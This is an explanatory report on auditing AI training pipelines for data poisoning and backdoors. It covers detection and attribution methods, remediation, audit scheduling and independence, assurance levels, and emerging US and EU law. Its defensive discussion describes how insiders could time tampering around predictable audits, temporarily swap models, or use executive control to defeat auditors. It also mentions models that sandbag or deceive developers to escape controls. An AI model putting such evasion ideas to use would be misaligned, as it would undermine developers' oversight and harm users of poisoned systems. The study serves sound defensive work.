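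Access to the models' internals didn't help. The black-box comparison placed the right task among the top three for 73 Llama models, while the two comparisons of internal activations did so for only 25 and 29. The activation comparisons did better with clean fine-tuned models as an extra reference, but an auditor would rarely have a clean model trained on the same task.

The method depends heavily on its list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the targeted task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. It also identified fewer targets when the ordinary training data covered more tasks: 8 of 12 with 20 tasks, but at most 2 with 40 or 100. Extending the shortlist from three tasks to ten brought the number back to 8, but generating answers took more than three times as much computing. Commercial post-training covers many more tasks, so a developer would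 need a long shortlist and a lot of computing.

The method also assumes that the base model is sound. If both models have the same backdoor, comparing them may reveal nothing. The method is therefore best for checking one stage of post-training, or a contractor's work on a trusted model.

### Tracing a behaviour to its source

Once an auditor knows the planted phrase, a text search may find the training examples that contain it. But a search can fail when a behaviour doesn't resemble the data that caused it. For example, models fine-tuned on insecure code can start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects, and an auditor who searched that code for such advice would find none.

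Data attribution is the name for methods that estimate how much each training sample contributed to a behaviour. In principle, the auditor could remove one sample, train the model again and see whether the behaviour changed. For a million samples, that would take a million training runs. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

influence ≈ g(behaviour) · H⁻¹ · g(sample)

Here g(behaviour) is the gradient for the suspicious answer, the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that answer more likely. g(sample) is the gradient for the training sample, the direction in which training on that sample moves the weights. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the weights change. It has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) calls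 the exact method intractable for large language models.

An approach that takes less computation leaves out H and compares the two gradients directly. Suppose a model has only three weights, and the gradient for the suspicious answer is (2, −1, 0). Sample A has the gradient (1, −1, 3) and sample B has (−1, 0, 5). The auditor multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, which gives 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 for A and −2 + 0 + 0 = −2 for B. Training on A pushed the model towards the suspicious answer, and training on B pushed it away, so A ranks higher.

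Reddy and colleagues made this practical for large datasets by compressing the gradients and computing them only for the model's last four blocks of layers. They processed 939,343 post-training examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips. At that rate, a billion similar documents would take about 8,500 chip-hours, though a larger model would need more.

Researchers tested whether gradients could be used to trace a model's harmful answers back to its training data. They used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. They collected harmful answers from models trained on the insecure code, then checked whether the insecure examples had gradients more like those of the harmful answers than the secure examples did. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, which is not much better than guessing (0.5).

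The usefulness of these AUC scores to an audit depends on how many bad examples rank near the top. Suppose 250 of 100,000 examples are bad, and the scores of the good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.865, an auditor who accepted a 1% false positive rate would flag about 1,000 good examples and 55 bad ones. A random sample of the same size would contain two or three bad ones. With an AUC of 0.604, the auditor would flag only about six bad ones. Tracing can therefore save reviewers a great deal of time, but they still have to check the flagged examples because most of them may be good.

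To test a tracing method, researchers need to know in advance which training samples caused the behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes mixing a few samples known to cause a bad behaviour, including backdoor samples, into a large clean dataset. The method scores well if it ranks the known samples highest. In a real investigation, the best confirmation is to remove the suspected samples and retrain. This takes a lot of computing even for modest research. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, reports that checking its attributions this way took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or almost eight months on a single GPU.

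Different attribution methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose a method that supports their claim. A developer might, for instance, prefer a ranking that traces a problem to a supplier's data. The auditor should therefore choose the methods before seeing any results and report the results of every one.

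Tracing also requires an example of the bad behaviour, which the auditor may not have if a backdoor's trigger is still unknown. The auditor also needs the complete training data, because some training example will always rank highest, even when the real cause is missing from the records.

### Repairing the damage

After a confirmed finding, the developer should quarantine the suspect data, blocking its use in training but keeping it as evidence. Deciding how much to quarantine is harder, since a ranking has no natural cut-off. Reddy and colleagues removed about 188,000 examples, the 20% of a post-training dataset most closely aligned with unsafe answers, and trained models on the rest. This reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak by up to 22% and largely preserved the models' abilities. Their dataset contained ordinary examples that happened to weaken safety, so the result doesn't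 show that the same approach would remove a deliberate backdoor.

However, removal may not have to be complete. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor but 100 did not. If the same held for a commercial model, finding and removing 150 of the 250 before retraining might be enough to prevent the backdoor.

The developer then uses the training data records to find when the model first trained on the suspect data. After verifying the hash and signature of the last checkpoint before that point, the developer restarts training from it. If the poisoned data entered in post-training, the developer can go back to the end of pre-training and keep most of the expensive work.

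Poison in the pre-training data is much harder to undo. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random over a run of 100,000 steps, the first will appear at about step 400 on average. If the developer saved its first checkpoint at step 1,000, there is a 92% chance that the model had already been trained on at least one poisoned document. A cautious developer would have to restart training from the beginning, though others might accept an early checkpoint that they couldn't be sure was clean, since a few poisoned documents probably have little effect.

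Repairing the existing model would be cheaper than retraining. The TrojAI teams tried fine-tuning the backdoor away, pruning parts of the network, and training a new model to imitate the old one. Reese and colleagues report that such methods can reduce the threat, but that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem. The developer can't be certain that a repaired model is clean, so for an important system it is better used as a stopgap during retraining.

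The retrained model needs the same tests as the old one, plus a direct test of the behaviour the auditor found. This test is far easier than the original search, because the auditor now knows what to look for. Passing it shows only that this backdoor is gone, and whoever planted it may have planted others.

The developer also has to find every model derived from the bad one, including fine-tuned versions, compressed copies, smaller models trained to imitate it, and any model that learned from text it wrote or answers it scored. Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor could survive later training on clean data, so a fine-tuned version may still carry it even if its own data was clean. The auditor can test each of these models for the known behaviour, but the developer should rebuild the important ones from the repaired model even if they pass. If the developer published the weights, it can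 warn users but can't recall the copies.

The model's past work may need checking too. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model with a backdoor that goes unnoticed for nine months of use. In their scenario, companies and government agencies have to treat all the software they updated in that time as compromised, because they can't tell which code is safe. A developer can limit this damage by recording when each version of a model was in use, so that they know which code to review.

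## How often audits are done and what the interval achieves

In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a compromised coding model, the backdoor went unnoticed for nine months. More frequent audits might have found it sooner, but only if they were able to detect it.

Developers can time their checks by calendar, by event or continuously. A calendar audit happens at a fixed interval, such as every quarter. An event audit happens when something changes, such as when a supplier delivers new data, a training run is about to start, the training software saves a checkpoint, or a manager approves a release. A continuous check is a program that runs all the time, such as one that hashes every file written to storage. Unlike runtime monitoring, it checks the pipeline rather than the deployed model. It counts as part of an audit only if someone independent reviews the results.

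Event audits can catch bad data before it does harm, but a tamperer who bypasses the official process may not trigger one. Calendar audits don't depend on anyone reporting a change. Continuous checks can react within minutes, but only to things a program can recognise.

### What the guidance recommends

The NSA and its partners tie most of their recommended checks to events. They want developers to clean the data before every process that changes a model's parameters, and to verify it whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. They also want curators who publish lists of web addresses to download the content again periodically to see whether it has changed, but they give no interval.

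The agencies recommend "regular training data audits" as a remedy for statistical bias. An auditor looking for bias measures common features of a dataset, such as how well it represents different groups, and could easily overlook 250 poisoned documents. The agencies also recommend regular checks for data drift, a gradual change in the inputs that a system receives after deployment. They say the interval depends on the application and suggest continuous monitoring for high-stakes uses such as healthcare. Their guidance supports checking for poison when particular events occur, but doesn't set a schedule for it.

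Banerjee and Aarne want automated black-box and white-box tests at every checkpoint, including after pre-training and during post-training. This would help an auditor find when a problem began. If a bias is absent at step 40,000 and present at step 41,000, the auditor can start with the data from those 1,000 steps.

Testing every checkpoint is practical only with automated tests. A run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps produces 100 models. The human testers in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game first spent an average of 32 hours on each model. At that rate, 100 checkpoints would take one full-time tester more than a year and a half. Developers could run a short automated suite at each checkpoint and use human testers only at the end of each training stage.

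The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, call for an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. Auditors should check that the developer's policies define how often audits happen and which events trigger them, such as retraining. Developers should look for poisoning "continuously" and validate the consistency of training data "regularly", though the guidelines don't specify an interval for this validation. Much of the assessor's work is to confirm that the developer has these checks and uses them, so a developer could pass the annual assessment without the assessor searching the data for poison.

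Ordinary corporate audits are even less frequent. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that companies typically audit high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years, and low-risk areas every two to three years. Gomez and colleagues think this is too infrequent for the parts of an AI company that change fastest. Major model releases come roughly every 110 days, so three could pass between annual audits.

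Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for governance and stable infrastructure, and half-yearly or quarterly audits for models and fast-changing systems where the stakes justify them. For unexpected events, they suggest rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance. They acknowledge that even high-risk industries rarely document quarterly audits, because a formal audit often takes several weeks and occupies both the auditors and the staff being audited. Continuous checks reduce this burden, but the company has to build and maintain them, and someone has to audit the checking software too.

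### What developers have published

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. About once a year, the company will commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Neither is an audit of the training pipeline, and the policy gives no interval for auditing training data.

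The policy describes a plan for continuous checks, which Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state. The company would keep logs of all critical AI-development activity and use AI to analyse them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training data that conflicts with the published principles for its models. This would cover most of the pipeline, but it is a goal, and Anthropic links it to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

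Anthropic already monitors some training data, according to its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. A later correction clarifies that the company tested one key component of the monitoring system against simulated attacks, not the full system.

An event can also trigger a review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, while the company built a classifier to monitor them. Most of the training then resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed paused until staff could review them manually.

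A short interval can also reduce the quality of the work. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of capability tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra days had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. An auditor with a fixed deadline faces the same pressure to skip the slow parts, such as reading flagged documents.

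Other developers' published schedules mostly cover capability tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model-testing organisation METR, found that these policies typically schedule evaluations during training and before and after deployment. Such evaluations measure what a model can do, so they would probably reveal a backdoor only by accident. A developer's testing schedule is therefore not evidence of how often anyone audits its data.

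### How long tampering goes unnoticed

Suppose an auditor checks the pipeline every T days and someone tampers with it at a random time. The next audit is T/2 days away on average. If each audit has an independent chance d of detecting the tampering, detection takes 1/d audits on average. The first comes after T/2 days and each of the others after a further T days, so the expected delay is:

T/2 + (1/d − 1) × T = T(1/d − 1/2)

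If audits take place every 90 days and each audit has a 50% chance of detecting a problem, the expected delay before detection is 90 × 1.5 = 135 days. The table shows other combinations.

| Interval between audits | Delay if each audit detects 100% | Delay at 50% | Delay at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 183 days | 548 days | 3,468 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 135 days | 855 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 45 days | 285 days |

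A yearly audit that always detects tampering finds it sooner, on average, than a monthly audit that detects it 10% of the time. In general, doubling the chance of detection reduces the average delay more than halving the interval does. If audits happen every 90 days and each has a 50% chance of detecting tampering, raising that chance to 100% cuts the average delay to 45 days, while auditing twice as often cuts it to 67.5 days.

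Some delays are also much longer than the average. With quarterly audits and a 50% chance of detection, one case in eight gets past three audits in a row and so remains undetected for at least six months. The formula also leaves out the time an audit takes. If the auditor needs six weeks to collect the evidence and report, the average rises from 135 days to 177.

### When more audits add nothing

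The formula assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the tampering, which is often false. A filter run on the same data every week will flag the same documents each time.

A method might always detect half of all kinds of tampering and never detect the other half. Its average detection rate is 50%, the same as in the example above. If the misses were independent, four quarterly audits would catch 94% of cases. But this method misses the same kinds every time, so it catches 50% no matter how many audits are done. Quarterly audits find the detectable cases after 45 days on average.

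Published results suggest that repeated audits tend to miss the same kinds of poisoning, rather than each having an independent chance of catching them. The filters that Draganov and colleagues tested did well at detecting a conspicuous planted word but missed nearly all the poison with no visible content. Banerjee and Aarne list three kinds of poisoning for which they knew of no detection technique. For those, d is zero, so auditing more often does not help.

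When an audit method cannot detect some kinds of tampering, the auditor should add a different method. If a second method catches half of what the first one misses, using both raises the share of tampering the audits can detect from 50% to 75%. Using the first method monthly instead of quarterly leaves it at 50%. In the study by Lamerton and Roger, reading a sample of the training conversations revealed poisoning that thousands of test answers had not. Asking the same questions again would probably have added little.

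Repeating a method helps when each round examines something new. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 training segments were altered, and an auditor who re-ran 50 at random had a 40% chance of finding an altered one. A second random draw of 50 raises the chance to about 64%. New samples of documents and new test prompts help in the same way, as long as the auditor would recognise the tampering on seeing it.

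An auditor should also re-examine old training data when a better detection method appears, which is possible only if the developer has kept the data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that developers could filter out poison before training, save all the training data to inform later audits of the model, or do both.

### The cheapest interval

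Frequent audits cost more, and infrequent audits leave tampering in place for longer. For a perfect audit, the cheapest interval follows from three quantities:

- c, the cost of one audit
- λ, the average number of tampering events per year
- h, the harm done by one undetected event per year

If T is now the interval in years, the developer does 1/T audits a year, which cost c/T. Each tampering event goes undetected for T/2 years on average, so the expected harm is λhT/2 a year. The total annual cost is:

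c/T + λhT/2

The total is lowest where a small change in T makes no difference to it, which means where −c/T² + λh/2 = 0. Solving for T gives:

T = √(2c/(λh))

If an audit costs $50,000, tampering occurs once every two years (λ = 0.5), and each year of undetected tampering causes $2 million in harm, the cheapest interval between audits is √0.1, or 0.316 years, which is about 115 days. The table compares this interval with others, using the same made-up inputs.

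| Interval | Audits, per year | Expected harm, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $608,000 | $41,000 | $649,000 |
| 90 days | $203,000 | $123,000 | $326,000 |
| about 115 days | $158,000 | $158,000 | $316,000 |
| 180 days | $101,000 | $247,000 | $348,000 |
| 365 days | $50,000 | $500,000 | $550,000 |

With these inputs, any interval from 90 to 180 days costs within about 10% of the minimum, so a developer wouldn't need to find the exact optimum. Getting the inputs right matters more, but nobody knows how often tampering happens. If it happened once every 20 years, the cheapest interval would be a year. If the harm were $200 million a year, which is conceivable for a model that writes software for banks and governments, the cheapest interval would be about 12 days. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing audits than for choosing an interval.

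This is why a developer should run cheaper checks more often. If an automated hash check costs $50 and the other inputs stay the same, the cheapest interval is under four days. A check that costs a few cents should run almost continuously, and an investigation by a team of specialists perhaps once or twice a year.

The best interval for an imperfect audit depends on why it misses tampering. Suppose it detects 50% of tampering events. If the misses are independent, each event lasts longer on average than it would with a perfect audit, so the developer should audit more often, about every 67 days. If the misses come from a blind spot, the audit can never detect half of the events, and their harm is the same at any interval. Each audit then prevents less harm, so the best interval rises to about 163 days, and the developer would do better to spend the savings on a second detection method.

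### Why the audit should come before training

The cost formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily, but poisoned documents in storage do no damage until a training run uses them. An auditor who finds them before the run can have them removed. If the auditor finds them afterwards and the developer can't remove the resulting behaviour, the developer may have to restart the run, which Banerjee and Aarne say would be "financially catastrophic".

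In another illustrative case, a training run costs $100 million, there is a 1% chance that its data contains effective poison, and an audit would detect the poison half the time. If finding the poison late means repeating the whole run, auditing before the run instead of after it saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $500,000, which is ten times the cost of the $50,000 audit. For a $1 million fine-tuning run, the average saving is only $5,000, so a cheap automated check makes more sense unless the model will have a sensitive use.

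An early audit misses any files that engineers add between the audit and the start of training. The auditor should sign a manifest of the audited data, and the training software should not start unless the data still matches it. In reinforcement learning, a manifest can't cover all the data because the model produces much of it during the run. The auditor can examine the tasks and scoring rules beforehand, but someone has to check the rest in batches while training continues.

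Later audits are still necessary, since checking the data can't reveal a checkpoint swapped afterwards or an update altered during the run. A test between training and release comes too late to save the cost of the run, but it can protect users.

### Keeping the timing unpredictable

The 135-day figure assumed that tampering happens at a random time, but an insider who knows the schedule can choose the time. If audits happen on the first day of each quarter, the insider can tamper on the second day. The next audit is then almost 90 days away instead of an average of 45, and with a 50% chance of detection at each audit, the expected delay rises from 135 days to about 180.

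Periodic audits are even less effective against temporary tampering. An insider could replace the approved model for ten days mid-quarter and then restore it, and a quarterly hash check would find nothing wrong. The agencies recognise the same weakness in Wikipedia's snapshots, which are taken on known dates, and recommend randomising the order in which collectors take them.

Suppose the auditor instead audits at random, with a 1 in 90 chance each day. The average number of audits stays the same, but the insider can no longer predict when there will be none. A ten-day swap now has about an 11% chance of overlapping with an audit, and a 30-day swap about 28%. These chances are modest, but they might deter an insider who would lose a career or go to prison if caught.

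Random timing can lengthen the wait for the next audit. With a daily draw, the wait averages about 90 days whenever the tampering starts. A well-informed insider can get as long a wait under a fixed schedule, but for tampering unrelated to the schedule, such as poison in a web crawl, a fixed schedule's average wait is only 45 days. Auditing on one random day in each quarter is a compromise that reduces the average wait for unrelated tampering to about 53 days. However, an insider who sees an audit in early January then knows that the next one can't come before April. Developers can avoid this by keeping the fixed audits before training runs and adding surprise checks that are easy enough to repeat at any time.

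Staff must also be unable to predict surprise checks. Gomez and colleagues describe the usual audit plan as a board-approved schedule of the areas that auditors will examine over the next 12 months. Anyone who sees the dates can work around them, so the plan should give the number of surprise checks but not their dates. The auditor also needs permanent access to the storage systems and logs, because requesting access two weeks in advance would warn staff of the check. Hash checks and document samples can be done this way, but interviews and walkthroughs can't because they need the cooperation of busy staff.

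Good logs make the timing of audits less important. If the storage system records every model replacement in a log that an insider can't edit, an auditor who arrives two months later can still see that someone swapped the model and restored it ten days later.

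## Who carries out the audits and what the law requires

Surprise checks work only if the auditor can open the storage systems without asking the people under suspicion, and can report to someone with the power to act. Both depend largely on who employs the auditor.

### Internal teams, hired firms and governments

A developer's own audit team usually has the best access. Its members know the pipeline, can read the private post-training data and can run checks every day. But they depend on the company for their pay and promotion, and some may have helped build the systems they examine.

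A hired firm depends less on any one client, but it still wants its contract renewed and sees only what that contract allows. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that developers typically negotiate these contracts one by one, rarely publish the terms, and can strongly influence what outsiders assess and publish. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties to clients and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, the US non-profit that oversees the accountants of listed companies. Because few firms have all the skills a pipeline audit needs, Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialists.

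Government auditors don't depend on fees from the developers they audit, and intelligence agencies may know which foreign states are trying to recruit insiders. But their access often depends on consent. A US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the framework is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Early access to a model also doesn't give the agencies its training data. A model might also be secretly loyal to a government, in which case that government's own auditors would offer little protection.

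A developer could sensibly use its internal team for daily checks and an outside firm to repeat a sample of them. The outside firm should also examine the internal team and any findings that managers told the team to drop.

### When the suspect runs the company

Suppose a chief executive tells two engineers to add 2,000 examples to a post-training dataset and calls the work a confidential customer project. Both engineers approve and sign the change. The files match the manifest and the log shows two approvals, so every check on the records passes. When the internal audit team asks about the examples, the chief executive replies that the team isn't cleared to see them.

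If the audit team reports to the chief executive, the inquiry probably goes no further than the chief executive. If it reports to a committee of independent directors, the committee can order someone to open the files. This works less well if the chief executive is a founder who holds most of the voting shares and can replace the directors.

An outside audit firm isn't independent of the chief executive if the chief executive chose it, set the scope of its work and decides whether to renew its contract. A committee of directors should therefore hire and dismiss the firm. The auditor also needs the right to interview the engineers without a manager present, and a copy of the dataset's hash that the chief executive can't access.

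The chief executive may still refuse to hand over the examples. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. In this case the auditor would report that they couldn't rule out tampering, and the directors or a regulator would have to decide how to respond. Brundage and colleagues also propose protected channels and bounties for whistleblowers, which could matter more here than any technical test, because the two engineers already know about the examples.

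None of this helps much against an executive who controls the board, the machines and the auditor's contract. In that case, only someone with legal power over the company can force it to open its files.

### Judging a filter without giving it away

Auditors will struggle to identify what a filter misses if they can't see how it works, but Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep filters secret from potential attackers. Forethought suggests that companies may also need to restrict details of their audits if research shows that practising against those audits gives attackers a strong advantage.

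Letting a few auditors see a filter's rules may add little risk, and keeping them out leaves the engineers who already know the rules unchecked. If 40 engineers know the rules, adding three vetted auditors raises the number of people who could leak them to 43.

Developers can reduce the risk further by supervising access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, under confidentiality agreements with penalties. They take the idea partly from company mergers, where a "clean team" studies confidential information in a "clean room" and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

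Another option is to have one auditor examine the filters, another the training logs and a third the weights, so that no single auditor could reveal the whole defence. However, if one supplier's deliveries bypass a sound filter and the logs are complete, neither the filter auditor nor the log auditor would notice. A lead auditor who sees everything could find that gap, but an attacker would also gain the most by bribing that person.

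Some tests don't require the auditor to see the rules. In a canary test, the auditor can submit planted samples and learn only how many the filter caught. Each result reveals a little about the filter, so the developer should limit the number of rounds.

Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that can watch the tests can prepare the model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the developer can't observe or influence. They report that OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried its PySyft framework with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on protected NVIDIA chips. The trials covered only small systems that weren't in production.

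### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The table shows what the auditor sees of the training at each level and what they have to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Evidence about training | What the auditor still assumes |
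|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements about its training processes | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, subsets of the data, records of computing use | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic proof of their origin | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
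| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody is using a completely new evasion method or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

AAL-1 was already achievable in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

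An AAL-1 audit would be very unlikely to detect tampering with training data, because the auditor doesn't see the data. At AAL-2, a dishonest company could leave out the poisoned files if it picked the subset of the data to be audited, so the auditor should choose at random from a manifest that the company has already signed. AAL-2 auditors also check that the model they tested is the one users get, which would expose many swaps.

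AAL-3 adds compute accounting, which compares the company's chip use with the training it has declared. This can reveal a large hidden training run, but it could easily miss a small one. Training a trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a millionth of 10²⁶, a common legal threshold for a frontier model. To find a run that small, an auditor would do better to check that each signed checkpoint follows from the one before.

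The chief executive in the earlier example might defeat even an AAL-3 audit by ordering the staff who maintain the monitoring to help deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 can't detect very sophisticated deception in which several parties collude or someone has compromised the monitoring. AAL-4 is meant to detect such deception by using several independently selected audit teams. The two levels they recommend for now are suited to finding carelessness, and passing either doesn't show that a company's leaders are honest.

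They also warn against judging a company by one product, because an auditor may correctly find that a public model is secure and miss the poorly protected machines that train its successor. They therefore want audits to cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use.

### What industry guidelines and certificates cover

The Cloud Security Alliance gives more detailed instructions for auditing a model provider, meaning a company that trains models for others to build on. Among other things, the auditor should:

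- confirm that independent audits cover the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure
- list every model developed or changed in the audit period, and compare the list with training job logs and deployment records
- confirm that the provider signs weights and checkpoints, tracks their versions and validates them before deployment
- check that the provider tests for poisoning and deals with what it finds
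- review dataset licences and contracts with data suppliers
- check that someone retested any model the provider repaired after an earlier audit.

The guidelines cover training data and tampering. Comparing the list of models with job logs is especially useful because it can reveal training jobs that produced no listed model, which need explaining. But the guidelines don't set a minimum true positive rate for poisoning tests, so a weak test could satisfy them.

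The auditor may also use certificates from other audits as evidence, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. This certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year and a full audit to renew it. The standard's controls include the quality, provenance and preparation of data, so tampering is partly within its scope. However, the certificate covers the company's management system, so the certifying auditor might confirm that the company has a procedure for recording provenance and follows it in a few sampled cases, without inspecting the data for poison.

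### Illinois: the first compulsory audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an audit every year from 1 January 2028. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with less computing doesn't count as a frontier model, however capable it is.

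Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, though it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. This is close to the supervised access that Brundage and colleagues propose.

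Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for a company that spends $100 million on a training run, so a damaging public report may be the stronger incentive.

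The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. A framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That covers an engineer who swaps a checkpoint. The section doesn't mention poisoning or require anyone to inspect training data.

It is unclear how the wording applies to a poisoned dataset, which changes the weights through a training run that the developer authorised. The wording is even harder to apply to the chief executive's 2,000 examples, because the person who ordered the change had the authority to approve it. Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity avoids this problem by covering secret changes as well as unauthorised ones.

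If a developer chooses to include data checks in its framework, the Act would require the developer to carry them out and the auditor to examine whether it did. If the framework doesn't cover data, the auditor could find full compliance without examining any training files.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but according to Latham & Watkins, neither state requires an audit like the one in Illinois. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours, the same as Illinois.

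Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois definitions closely follow those of the other two states. Under the Illinois law, developers must report unauthorised modification of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

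If an audit finds a backdoor in a released model before anyone has used the trigger, the developer could probably repair the model without reporting the backdoor. Nobody has been hurt, and the model may not have deceived its developer in the sense the law requires. Reports under these laws are therefore unlikely to provide the missing evidence on how often tampering happens.

### The White House accord

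Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding.

The accord has four layers. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. The committee helps guard against a dishonest executive, provided the auditor can reach it directly.

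Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls and aim to hold a first committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

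webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports the terms in more detail. The companies are to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models "during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. None of the four layers, as reported, mentions training data or tampering. The auditor's task is to assess whether the company's controls work as intended, so a company without controls on its data may give the auditor nothing to assess there. The internal standards due in January are an opportunity to add some.

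### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data ("data poisoning") or pre-trained components ("model poisoning"). High-risk systems include those that employers use to choose staff and banks use to assess borrowers.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, so an independent auditor may not check the protection against poisoning even after the duties apply.

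Under the separate rules for general-purpose models, developers must document where their training data came from and how they curated it. Developers of the most capable models must also test them and provide adequate cybersecurity. The articles on these models don't mention data poisoning. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system on a general-purpose model could therefore have a duty to guard against model poisoning while depending on another company for the evidence.

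### What companies may be doing now

Tom Davidson of Forethought described three levels of company security in January 2026, in what the organisation calls a rough research note:

- Plan A: the company prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model or its prompt, audits the finished model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data.
- Plan B: the company does the same but doesn't track the training data.
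- Plan C: the company only audits the finished model.

Davidson wrote that he suspected frontier companies were then at Plan C, but his note gives no evidence for this.

Banerjee and Aarne judged that defences across the whole field were badly underdeveloped. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3, which resembles an independently checked Plan A, at least very difficult to achieve. Anthropic's plan to log and analyse all critical development activity was still a goal in July 2026.

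Anthropic, however, has reported that it monitors some of its training data, and NVIDIA has signed the models in its own catalogue since March 2025. Both practices go beyond testing finished models. But monitoring some data falls short of recording all of it in a form that insiders can't change, and a signature prevents someone from swapping the model only if the servers check it. The guess may be too pessimistic about particular companies but still right that none had reached Plan A. An AAL-2 audit could test part of the guess by comparing the deployed model with the approved one.

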